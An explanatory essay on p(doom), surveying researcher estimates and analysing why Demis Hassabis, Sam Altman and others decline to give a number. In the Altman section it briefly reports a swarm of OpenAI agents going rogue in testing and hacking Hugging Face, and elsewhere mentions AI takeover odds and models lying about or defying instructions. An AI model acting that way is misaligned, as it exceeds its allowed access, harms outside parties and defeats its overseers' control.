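# AI leaders and researchers who refuse to give a p(doom) number

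## What p(doom) asks, and the ways people avoid a number

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover, usually human extinction or the lasting loss of human control over the future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. AI researchers ask one another for their estimates at workshops and on podcasts, and journalists ask the heads of AI companies. Many people answer with a percentage, but several of the best-known people in the field do not, for reasons ranging from doubts about the arithmetic to doubts about the person asking.

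A p(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, with or without a statistical model behind it. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no past cases of people building machines more capable than themselves to count. A p(doom) therefore has to come from judgment about how AI systems behave, how fast they improve and how governments and companies will react. Credences must still be consistent, so a person who gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance cannot give extinction by 2050 a 20% chance. Over many questions, a good forecaster should also find that roughly one in ten of the things they rated at 10% came true. A forecast of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to score the forecast. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about whether a number that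 can't be checked is worth stating at all.

The earliest known use of the term was by a skeptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the discussion site of a community devoted to careful reasoning that took up the dangers of AI early. He wondered why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested that prophets of doom want attention and that doom sells. He was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general, not only those about AI. The term stayed an in-joke until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, began to warn the public about where the technology might lead. In an essay that year titled *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area whose icebreaker was to give your name and your p(doom).

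### One question, many answers

The question doesn't specify which event, by what date, or on what assumptions, all of which a forecaster would want to know. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that shows how much these details matter. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran it in May and June 2026 with its standing panel of AI experts. The panel forecast the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

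| Median expert's probability that AI kills over 10% of humanity | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The highest cell is 125 times the lowest, even though both are for the same event. Changing the event changes the estimate even more. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. None of these figures is for extinction, which is a much narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity.

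The two rows of the table are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of an outcome on a stated assumption. To get one overall figure a person must also decide how likely each assumption is. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities, the rule would be

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow),

where the bar means "given". Somebody who took the experts' medians for 2100 as their own, and thought the two scenarios equally likely, would arrive at 10% × 0.5 + 2% × 0.5, or 6%. Somebody certain of rapid progress would hold 10%. These two people agree entirely about how dangerous AI is in each scenario, and their p(doom)s differ only because they disagree about the speed of research.

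Public estimates seldom use consistent terms. Three from 2026, reported in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), cannot be ranked against each other because their timeframes and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Terms can also change in reporting. In the coverage of a resignation at Anthropic in September 2026, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's timeframe as "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it, which brings the deadline forward by about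 six years.

A lower threshold for "catastrophe" has a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a late-2025 study of 272 experts, counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years if things go on as they are. An earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about extinction and, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, produced a figure near 3% for the whole century. Both results can be right, but a headline that calls each of them "the risk of AI catastrophe" would make the experts look confused.

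A p(doom) number can also be ambiguous in two subtler ways. First, it may or may not already include the human response. Someone may give a low number because they expect alarm to make governments step in, and a listener may then take that number as a reason for calm. Second, it may reflect only the forecaster's own reading of the evidence, or it may also take other people's views into account. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10 to 20% after accounting for the views of others who are less worried, and either figure could be reported as his p(doom).

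### What people answer

Published estimates of p(doom) range from near 0% to near 100%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put it below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put it above 99.9%. In the newest large survey of AI researchers, the median answer is 10% and the mean is 18.3%.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run that survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580. In the general question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human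 extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 researchers. The figures most often quoted from it, a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%, come from a version of the question limited to the next hundred years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for the general question, so those are the figures to compare with the 2024 results. On this comparison, the median doubled in a year while the mean rose by about two points. I would not make much of the doubling, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

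These numbers may not represent the field. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the respondents to the December 2024 round gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. The results also depend on who is asked. When organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the question to their audience beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%.

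Interviews, unlike surveys, show when people would rather not answer, and people avoid giving a plain number in a few recognizable ways.

### Five kinds of reply

The simplest way to avoid giving a p(doom) number is to refuse outright. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, believe there is no valid method for producing one, so they don't give a number.

Some people say only that the probability is above zero, which sounds more forthcoming than a refusal but conveys little more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the risk "non-zero". Taken literally, that could mean one in a billion or 99%. Listeners usually infer from the tone that the risk is more than negligible, since people rarely bother to say that a negligible risk is above zero, but the word itself doesn't state that.

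Some people criticize the question and then answer it. On the BBC in September 2026, Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and immediately added that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, once worked through a long calculation on stage, arrived at 19%, and told her audience not to listen to it very much because she might change it the next day.

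Decomposed odds are separate probabilities for different outcomes or steps, given instead of one total. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a set in 2023. He put roughly 20% on an AI takeover and roughly 50% on humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. These outcomes overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

Finally, a person may answer only in words. Christiano has also done this. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The statement includes a rough date and a fairly definite event but no probability, so one reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%.

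A refusal is any reply that gives neither a single number nor a numerical range for the outcome asked about. This includes flat refusals, bare lower bounds, decomposed odds and replies in words only, although a listener learns far more from decomposed odds than from the others, and "refusal" is an odd name for them. Any range counts as an answer, however wide, including the 10 to 90% that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, gave in 2023.

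People who criticize the question but still give a number are not refusers, though they share the refusers' doubts. Hinton, for example, thinks nobody can estimate the risk, yet he gives a figure. So the belief that p(doom) is unknowable does not by itself explain why someone declines to give a number. Refusers must have some further reason, perhaps a stricter view of what a public number is for or a worry about how others will use it.

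### A warning without a probability

Several people who avoid giving a number have still signed a warning about extinction. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, among them Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Interviewers have since asked all three executives for their p(doom).

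The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about, which is much of why so many people could sign it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both want it treated as a priority. If a signatory later refuses to give a number, the signature rules out the explanation that they think the danger too small to discuss, unless they have changed their mind. Critics at the time also suspected that some of the company leaders had signed for publicity or to shape regulation in their own favor.

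### Telling a reason from a motive

People who refuse to give a number generally state a reason, and others may infer a motive from their position and conduct. Executives attract the most suspicion. International Business Times reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the coverage in September 2026, alleged that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, some of the apparent modesty about numbers is message discipline, the practice of keeping public statements to agreed wording to control how people receive them. But this is one man's account of private conversations, and it cannot settle any particular case. Three checks on the public record can help. If a refusal fails one of them, the stated reason does not fully explain it, but that alone does not prove a hidden motive.

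An executive who offers a date for human-level AI, but says the chance of disaster is too uncertain to quantify, is applying that standard selectively. Many people in the industry forecast the date freely, though their forecasts are no more reliable than p(doom). In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098. The different treatment is partly defensible because forecasts of dates, unlike forecasts of extinction, can draw on measured trends in what AI systems can do, and events will eventually prove them right or wrong.

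One way to look for an employer's influence is to check whether a speaker's answer changed when their job did. If a researcher gave percentages as an academic but stopped on joining a company or a government, the new employer may be part of the reason. But new evidence about AI arrives over the same years. Christiano gave figures in 2023 and spoke of a "meaningful risk" in 2026. In between, he spent time as head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and AI progressed rapidly. The dates alone don't show how much each of these influenced his answer. The check works best when the change is sudden and the speaker offers no new argument for it.

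The most common objection to p(doom) is false precision, the impression that a figure is known more exactly than the evidence allows. That is a good reason not to say 13%, but someone with only this objection could still say "somewhere between 1 and 30%". Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland whose method Marcus discusses, starts from the decision that the number is supposed to inform. In his method, you first find the thresholds at which you would act differently, then estimate a plausible range. If the whole range falls between two thresholds, you can stop, because more precision wouldn't change your decision. Someone who would support the same policies at any p(doom) between 10 and 90% needs to know only whether the risk is in that range.

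Other objections apply to a range as much as to a single number. If no method can produce a meaningful probability for an unprecedented event, the ends of a range are as arbitrary as its middle. A range also doesn't help if the speaker doesn't know which outcome the interviewer means by "doom", although the speaker could pick a definition and answer. Marcus argues that being unable to estimate a danger doesn't protect anyone from it and doesn't excuse inaction, but he says only that his own p(doom) is neither 0 nor 100%.

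## Demis Hassabis: "non-zero", but no number

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and interviewers have asked him for his p(doom) at least three times since. He has given nearly the same answer each time, that the risk is above zero and nobody knows enough to put a figure on it.

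### Three interviews, one answer

The question came up in February 2024 on the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrased the answer in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. By his account, Hassabis said that the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun about the danger shows that nobody knows, and that it is nonsense to put a probability on it. He said he did know that the risk was non-zero. He wanted people to study it long before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent, and he hoped to have a better answer in five years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

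In July 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Hassabis for the probability that human civilization destroys itself. The question covered more than AI, but Hassabis answered about AI. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he said he had no number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", and he didn't know how other people were getting theirs. But he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough.

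Mike Allen of the news site Axios interviewed Hassabis on stage in San Francisco that December. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes him on "catastrophic outcomes" such as cyberattacks on energy and water systems, which he thought were probably almost happening already, but does not include an answer on p(doom). TeamDay's unofficial summary of the video, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, does include one. Hassabis again calls the risk non-zero, dismisses precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", and says that a non-zero risk demands significant resources and attention. Mowshowitz had noted the same word, "nonsense", almost two years earlier, so it is probably Hassabis's own.

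Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, has since given nearly the same reply. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) quotes her as saying "It's not zero" and "Anything beyond that is just me guessing". The similarity might be a sign of message discipline, but it is weak evidence, since colleagues often think alike and Sam Altman, at a rival company, has also said "not zero".

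Hassabis's answers add up to an argument:

1. A p(doom) number would imply precision that nobody has.
2. Leading experts, such as Hinton and LeCun, disagree about the danger.
3. The risk is still above zero and probably too large to ignore, and the possible benefits of AI are enormous.
4. So the rational course is to proceed with "cautious optimism" and to do perhaps ten times as much research on the risks.

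### Would a range do?

Hassabis told Fridman that nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve or how controllable they will be. This uncertainty counts against giving a single figure, but a wide range would avoid his objection by showing how little the speaker knows.

Scientists often use ranges for this purpose. In 1979 a panel of American climate scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the UN's climate panel was still giving the same range in 2013. For more than thirty years, nobody could say whether the true figure was closer to the bottom or the top, but governments could still learn from the range that the warming was unlikely to be trivial. Hassabis wants researchers to use the scientific method to define the risks of AI "more precisely", which suggests that he thinks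 p(doom) is a quantity people have so far measured badly. Scientists usually report a bad measurement with wide error bars.

One defence of refusing to give even a range is that its ends would also be falsely precise, since "1 to 30%" seems to exclude 31%, but adding "roughly" mostly solves this. Another is that an honest range might be too wide to be useful. But even if the range were 0.1% to 90%, many people would want to know that the head of Google DeepMind couldn't rule out 90%. A third is that headlines would report only the top of the range. They may well do so, but that is a worry about journalists rather than precision, and it is not the reason Hassabis gave Fridman.

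He could also say, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that no valid method exists for producing such a probability, which would rule out a range too. The word "nonsense" suggests this view, but "probably non-negligible" doesn't fit it. Calling a risk probably non-negligible is a rough judgment of its size, and someone who can make that judgment has some basis for a rough range.

Hassabis uses rough numbers elsewhere. He wants "10 times more effort" on safety research, and the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as expecting AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Nobody takes these figures for measurements, so the precision objection justifies withholding a single p(doom) figure but not a range.

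### When the experts disagree

The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun gives Hassabis some support for not giving a number, but not enough. Disagreement among well-informed people is evidence that the question is hard, but people can still form a view. Hinton, for example, lowered his own estimate to allow for colleagues who worry less.

An outsider could also combine the two men's figures. Take LeCun's as 0.01% and Hinton's as 15%, the middle of his adjusted 10 to 20%. The plain average is about 7.5%. Some forecasters would rather average the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. LeCun's odds are about 0.0001 and Hinton's about 0.176. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives

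√(0.0001 × 0.176) ≈ 0.0042,

which is a probability of about 0.4%. Two reasonable methods applied to the same two opinions thus give answers that differ by a factor of about 18. Hassabis could fairly point to this as proof that any single figure would be arbitrary. Yet "somewhere between 0.4 and 7.5%" would still tell a listener far more than "non-zero" does.

Mowshowitz has a different complaint. He argues that Hassabis has worked on AI for most of his life, so he ought to be able to judge whether Hinton or LeCun has the better arguments, instead of stopping at the fact that they disagree. This seems right, although an expert whose equally qualified peers disagree with him has some reason to move towards their views. Hassabis may be doing so. According to a listener's notes on DeepMind's own podcast, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he contrasted famous people who see no risks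 with Hinton, who sees lots, and said "I'm in the middle." That is a rough position, though he has never said where the middle is.

### What "non-zero" leaves open

The difference between two non-zero probabilities is easiest to see in expected deaths, meaning the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
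|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 |
| One in a million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 10% | 800 million |
| 50% | 4 billion |

An expected death toll is an average over possible futures. AI will either cause extinction or it won't, so nobody would see exactly 800 million deaths from this cause. The figures also leave out everyone who would have been born later. Even so, they show that "non-zero" can describe a danger on the scale of a single road accident or one many times worse than both world wars combined.

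"Non-negligible" rules out the smallest probabilities in the table, but how many depends on what the speaker is willing to neglect. People ignore a one-in-a-million chance in ordinary life, but a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which a government would spend a lot to prevent. Someone who reasons this way could call one in a million non-negligible, while someone who uses the word more loosely might mean at least 1%. Neither reading sets an upper limit. Calling a risk non-negligible does imply that somebody should be working on it, but that is more a claim about what to do than about how likely the event is. Mowshowitz noted that on Hard Fork, Hassabis wanted the world to prepare even if the risk was relatively small, but didn't say what would count as small.

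Hassabis is sure that the risk is non-zero but says only that it is "probably" non-negligible, so he allows that it might be negligible. P(doom) is a credence, a measure of what a person believes now, so it already includes that uncertainty. His wording makes sense if the risk is instead a fact about the world that research will eventually uncover, like the strength of a bridge. Still, his words imply a minimum p(doom) once he chooses values for them. If "probably" means a 70% chance, for example, and "non-negligible" means a risk of at least 1%, then his p(doom) must be at least 0.7 × 1%, or 0.7%.

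Another drawback of a bare lower bound is that new evidence can't change it. A person who says 10% one year and 20% the next has told the public that they think the risk has grown. Hassabis said "non-zero" in February 2024 and again in December 2025, and these answers don't show whether he became more or less worried in between.

### An even chance of AGI by 2030

About an hour before Fridman asked for his p(doom), Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at "sort of 50%". He also said it was "kind of 50/50" whether reaching AGI would take new ideas or only scaling up existing methods.

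He has kept making such forecasts. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI was 5 to 10 years away and would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. A month later, when the moderator at the World Economic Forum in Davos reminded him of his 50% estimate, he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to Versolexis' *Full discussion*. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he was saying AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. In an interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, he said he had "a probability distribution around the timings". So he is comfortable giving probabilities about AI and revising them in public.

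The best defence of treating the two forecasts differently starts with how well he has defined AGI. He told Fridman he would test for it by giving the system tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then letting a few hundred of the world's top experts look for an obvious flaw for a month or two. When Fridman asked for his p(doom), he defined doom only roughly, as human civilization destroying itself, and gave no date.

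Hassabis also has a track record to draw on when he forecasts AGI. According to the listener's account of the DeepMind podcast, he described the company as a 20-year project that began in 2010 and is on track. Having seen that forecast hold up for most of its span, he has some reason to trust his next one.

More importantly, measured trends can guide a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but p(doom) is mostly about what happens after those trends have produced something new. Hassabis said at Davos that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The outcome also depends on how governments and companies respond, including what Hassabis himself decides to do.

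This defence has real force, but Hassabis's AGI forecast isn't a simple extrapolation either. If AGI needs one or two breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, its date depends on when somebody will have an idea that nobody has had yet. Hassabis still gives a probability for that. If the outcome of AGI is harder to foresee than its arrival, his range for p(doom) should be wider than his range for the date, but that isn't a reason to have no range.

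His 50% even puts a limit on one version of p(doom). If only AGI could cause extinction, then

P(extinction by 2030) = P(AGI by 2030) × P(extinction by 2030 | AGI by 2030).

With the first factor at 50%, p(doom) for that date can't be higher than 50%, however dangerous AGI turns out to be. Someone who put the second factor between 1 and 20% would get a p(doom) of 0.5 to 10%. The limit is not very informative, and it weakens for later dates as the arrival of AGI becomes more likely. It also leaves out the danger that people might use weaker AI systems to do great harm, which Hassabis thinks is equally important to address. Still, he has already done some of the work of estimating p(doom).

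Ibrahim is more consistent here. She told Royle that nobody can really predict the future, and she applied this to optimistic forecasts too, such as Elon Musk's claim that money won't matter in 2036.

Imprecision may not fully explain why Hassabis gives a percentage for AGI but not even a range for doom. Mowshowitz suspected that public relations was another motive. He thought Hassabis's answer was a poor way to handle probabilities privately but plausibly a smart way to handle them in public, given how people react to a specific p(doom), and he doubted that Hassabis was being fully genuine. If Hassabis said 20%, people would ask why he was building the technology, and if he said 0.1%, they would ask why he had signed a warning about extinction. That gives him a reason to avoid a number, but it doesn't show that he acted on it. A wish to reassure the public also can't fully explain his answer,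 since he readily talks about catastrophic outcomes when nobody is asking him for a percentage.

### From uncertainty to "cautious optimism"

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander described a common mistake in arguments about AI, which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. People who make it reason that because a situation is too uncertain to predict, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of AI. Alexander gave the counterexample of an alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens intended, and nobody sensible would find that reassuring. Not knowing what will happen is a reason to take more outcomes seriously, including terrible ones. It is no better to infer near-certain doom from the same uncertainty.

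Hassabis treats uncertainty as a reason to prepare, not as a sign of safety, so he doesn't commit the fallacy in this form. His proposals have become more demanding. In 2025 he wanted ten times more research on the risks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for a body with the power to screen the most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mount.

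The weaker part of his argument is the conclusion that we should "proceed". He told Fridman that, with so much uncertainty and so much at stake on both sides, cautious optimism was "the only rational, sensible approach". But the same uncertainty and stakes could equally support waiting. To justify going ahead, he needs a further premise about the harm of delay. He does offer one, saying that humanity also faces climate change, aging and scarce resources, and that he would be really worried about its future if something like AI were not on the way.

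Whether that premise is enough depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die in the world each year. Suppose, very generously to AI, that AGI would at once prevent all of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives. Since extinction would kill 8 billion, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered p(doom) by more than

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

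No delay could pass this test for someone whose p(doom) is 0.1%, because there isn't that much risk to remove, while for someone at 20%, a year of safety research would only have to remove about a twenty-seventh of the danger. The calculation is crude because it ignores future generations, whose interests would favor delay, and the chance that a less careful developer gets there first, which might favor going ahead. But it shows that a rough idea of p(doom) can decide whether "proceed" is good advice, and "non-negligible" covers both of these estimates.

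Hassabis could reply that a laboratory doesn't need a p(doom) to act safely, because it can respond to what it observes. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2024 what would make him halt the training of a Gemini model, he suggested, by Mowshowitz's account, that one trigger might be a system that lied about its instructions or defied them. The company would then ideally pause until it understood why. His proposed watchdog could work similarly, testing models for dangerous abilities and calling for a slowdown when it found them.

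This is the best practical case for doing without a number, but it would be stronger if Hassabis had said which findings would lead to which actions. Mowshowitz wanted more detail and firmer commitments. The case also assumes that the warning signs will appear while there is still time to respond, although Hassabis says nobody knows how fast AI will take off or how controllable it will be. The research he wants may also come too late. In February 2024 he hoped to have a better answer in five years, which would be early 2029, and he forecasts an even chance of AGI by 2030.

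## Sam Altman: objecting to the scale

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Like Hassabis, he says the risk is above zero but doesn't give a number. He objects mainly because he thinks a number is the wrong thing to ask for, not because it would be imprecise. He would rather discuss what people have to do to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely.

### "It's not zero"

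Altman criticized asking people to rate the odds of AI wiping out humanity from one to 100 during a public conversation with Sally Kornbluth, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at the university on May 2, 2024. He said that whether you think the answer is 2, 10 or 90, "it's not zero". Eastwood's *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)*, MIT's own account of the event, reports that Altman was happy that doomsayers exist because they make people think harder about what they are doing. But he thought "the better question" was what needs to happen for people to navigate AI safely enough.

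Eastwood presents "not zero" as Altman's own p(doom). The fuller wording is less definite because it refers to whatever number the listener already has in mind, so someone at 2% can agree with it as easily as someone at 90%. It also leaves out everyone below 1%, such as LeCun.

Two other reports of the evening, MIT News' *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future* and The Tech's *ChatMIT* (2024), omit the exchange. Both report Altman's plea to the students to resist the idea that "the world is totally screwed" and that trying to solve problems is hopeless. He wasn't talking about p(doom) then, but the same impatience with fatalism may be part of why he dislikes the scale, since someone who hears "90" may conclude that there is nothing left to do.

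Altman also turns aside questions that have little to do with doom. At Harvard the day before, he was discussing whether researchers understand what every artificial neuron in a model is doing, and said he wasn't sure "that's the right question to focus on", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speaks About AI at Harvard* (Pasquini, 2024). In another Harvard interview that year, the investor Patrick Chung let him choose the question he would most like to hear about AGI, Business Insider reports. Altman chose two, both about what a good future with AGI would look like. He came closest that week to saying what frightens him when someone asked what keeps him up at night about AGI and he answered "The unknown," according to the HKS Student Review.

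### From "lights-out" to "unknown waters"

Altman used to speak about the danger much more vividly. In 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* reprints this. Taken literally, the remark puts his p(doom) above 50%, but Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, thinks Altman was at least partly joking.

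Altman gave serious warnings about AI in 2023. Shin quotes him calling the bad case "lights-out for all of us" and telling a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He also said he lost sleep over the thought that launching ChatGPT might already have been a terrible mistake. That May he signed the statement on extinction risk. But none of these warnings came with a probability. "Lights-out" describes how bad the worst case would be, not how likely it is, and immediately after saying it, he said he was more worried about accidental misuse in the short term.

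By 2024 Altman sounded calmer. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he said he was more concerned about subtle dangers than cataclysmic ones because people are more likely to overlook them. Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic* later reported his claim that AI will be smart enough to stop AI from destroying humanity. In July 2025 he was less sure, telling the comedian Theo Von that "No one knows what happens next". Lichtenberg (2025) used that line in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

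P(doom) came up again on October 1, 2025, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the first episode of MD MEETS, a podcast by Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer. Altman reportedly called the risk "big enough to take seriously", which, like Hassabis's "non-negligible", goes a little further than "not zero" without giving a size. Later that month he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate AI takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that in December he told *The Tonight Show* that "the rate of change" was one of his worries. He may be reluctant to estimate the risk of extinction partly because he worries more about other dangers.

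Altman sounded more worried again in September 2026. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused some of its training and was about to release a new model, Astra. Altman told Axios in an interview at a G20 summit in North Carolina, published as *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He also said "I don't want to go too doomer here" and that things had so far gone better than people expected, but he did not give a p(doom).

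Altman's statements about the size of the risk have hardly changed, but his policy on releasing models has. Before GPT-4 came out, he argued for releasing weak systems early and improving them gradually while the stakes were low (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). In 2026 he told Axios that "from here on" OpenAI would move only as fast as its progress on safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The new policy might mean that he now thinks a catastrophe is more likely, or only that he thinks the next models need more testing than the old ones.

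### Release now or wait?

One advantage of Altman's "better question" over p(doom) is that outsiders can check the answers, for example by following what happened to a company's promises. According to Time magazine's profile of him, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to the problem of keeping AI systems far smarter than humans under control. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, about two weeks after Altman's appearance at MIT.

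But people may need to ask how likely a catastrophe is to work out what needs to happen. For example, a company that has finished a new model might have to decide whether to release it now or spend another three months on safety testing.

Parts of this decision can be made without a probability. If a test takes an afternoon and could reveal that the model helps people make biological weapons, the company should run it whether the risk is 2% or 90%.

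Sometimes it is enough to know which option is safer. Altman argued that OpenAI should release models early because society adapts better to many small steps than to one big jump. If he was right, holding back weak models would have made a later catastrophe more likely and also cost OpenAI money. Releasing them would then have been the better choice whether it cut the risk from 10% to 9% or from 2% to 1.9%. A critic could reply that early releases also set off a race between companies, which makes everyone less careful. The critic and Altman would then disagree about whether releasing raises or lowers the risk, and a p(doom) from Altman wouldn't settle that.

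The decision is harder when the safer option is also the more expensive one, as Altman's remarks in 2026 suggest it will be from now on. The company then has to compare the risk of releasing with the cost of waiting, much as in the earlier example of delaying AGI by a year. Waiting is worth it if

(P(disaster | release now) − P(disaster | wait)) × L > C,

where L is the loss from a disaster and C is the cost of waiting. The difference in brackets is the amount of risk that waiting removes, so waiting is worth it when that amount is larger than C ÷ L. Suppose the feared disaster is a cyberattack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The table takes Altman's 2, 10 and 90 as the percentage points of risk that waiting would remove. All the dollar figures are invented.

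| Cost of waiting | Wait if it removes more than | 2 points | 10 points | 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.5 points | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| $50 billion | 5 points | Release | Wait | Wait |
| $500 billion | 50 points | Release | Release | Wait |

Altman's objection holds when waiting costs $5 billion, because people should make the same choice whichever of his three numbers they hold, and arguing about which is right would waste their time. When waiting costs more, the right choice depends on the number, so the argument is worth having. Somebody who thought waiting would lower the risk by only 0.1 points should release in every row, so knowing that the risk is "not zero" doesn't settle any of these cases.

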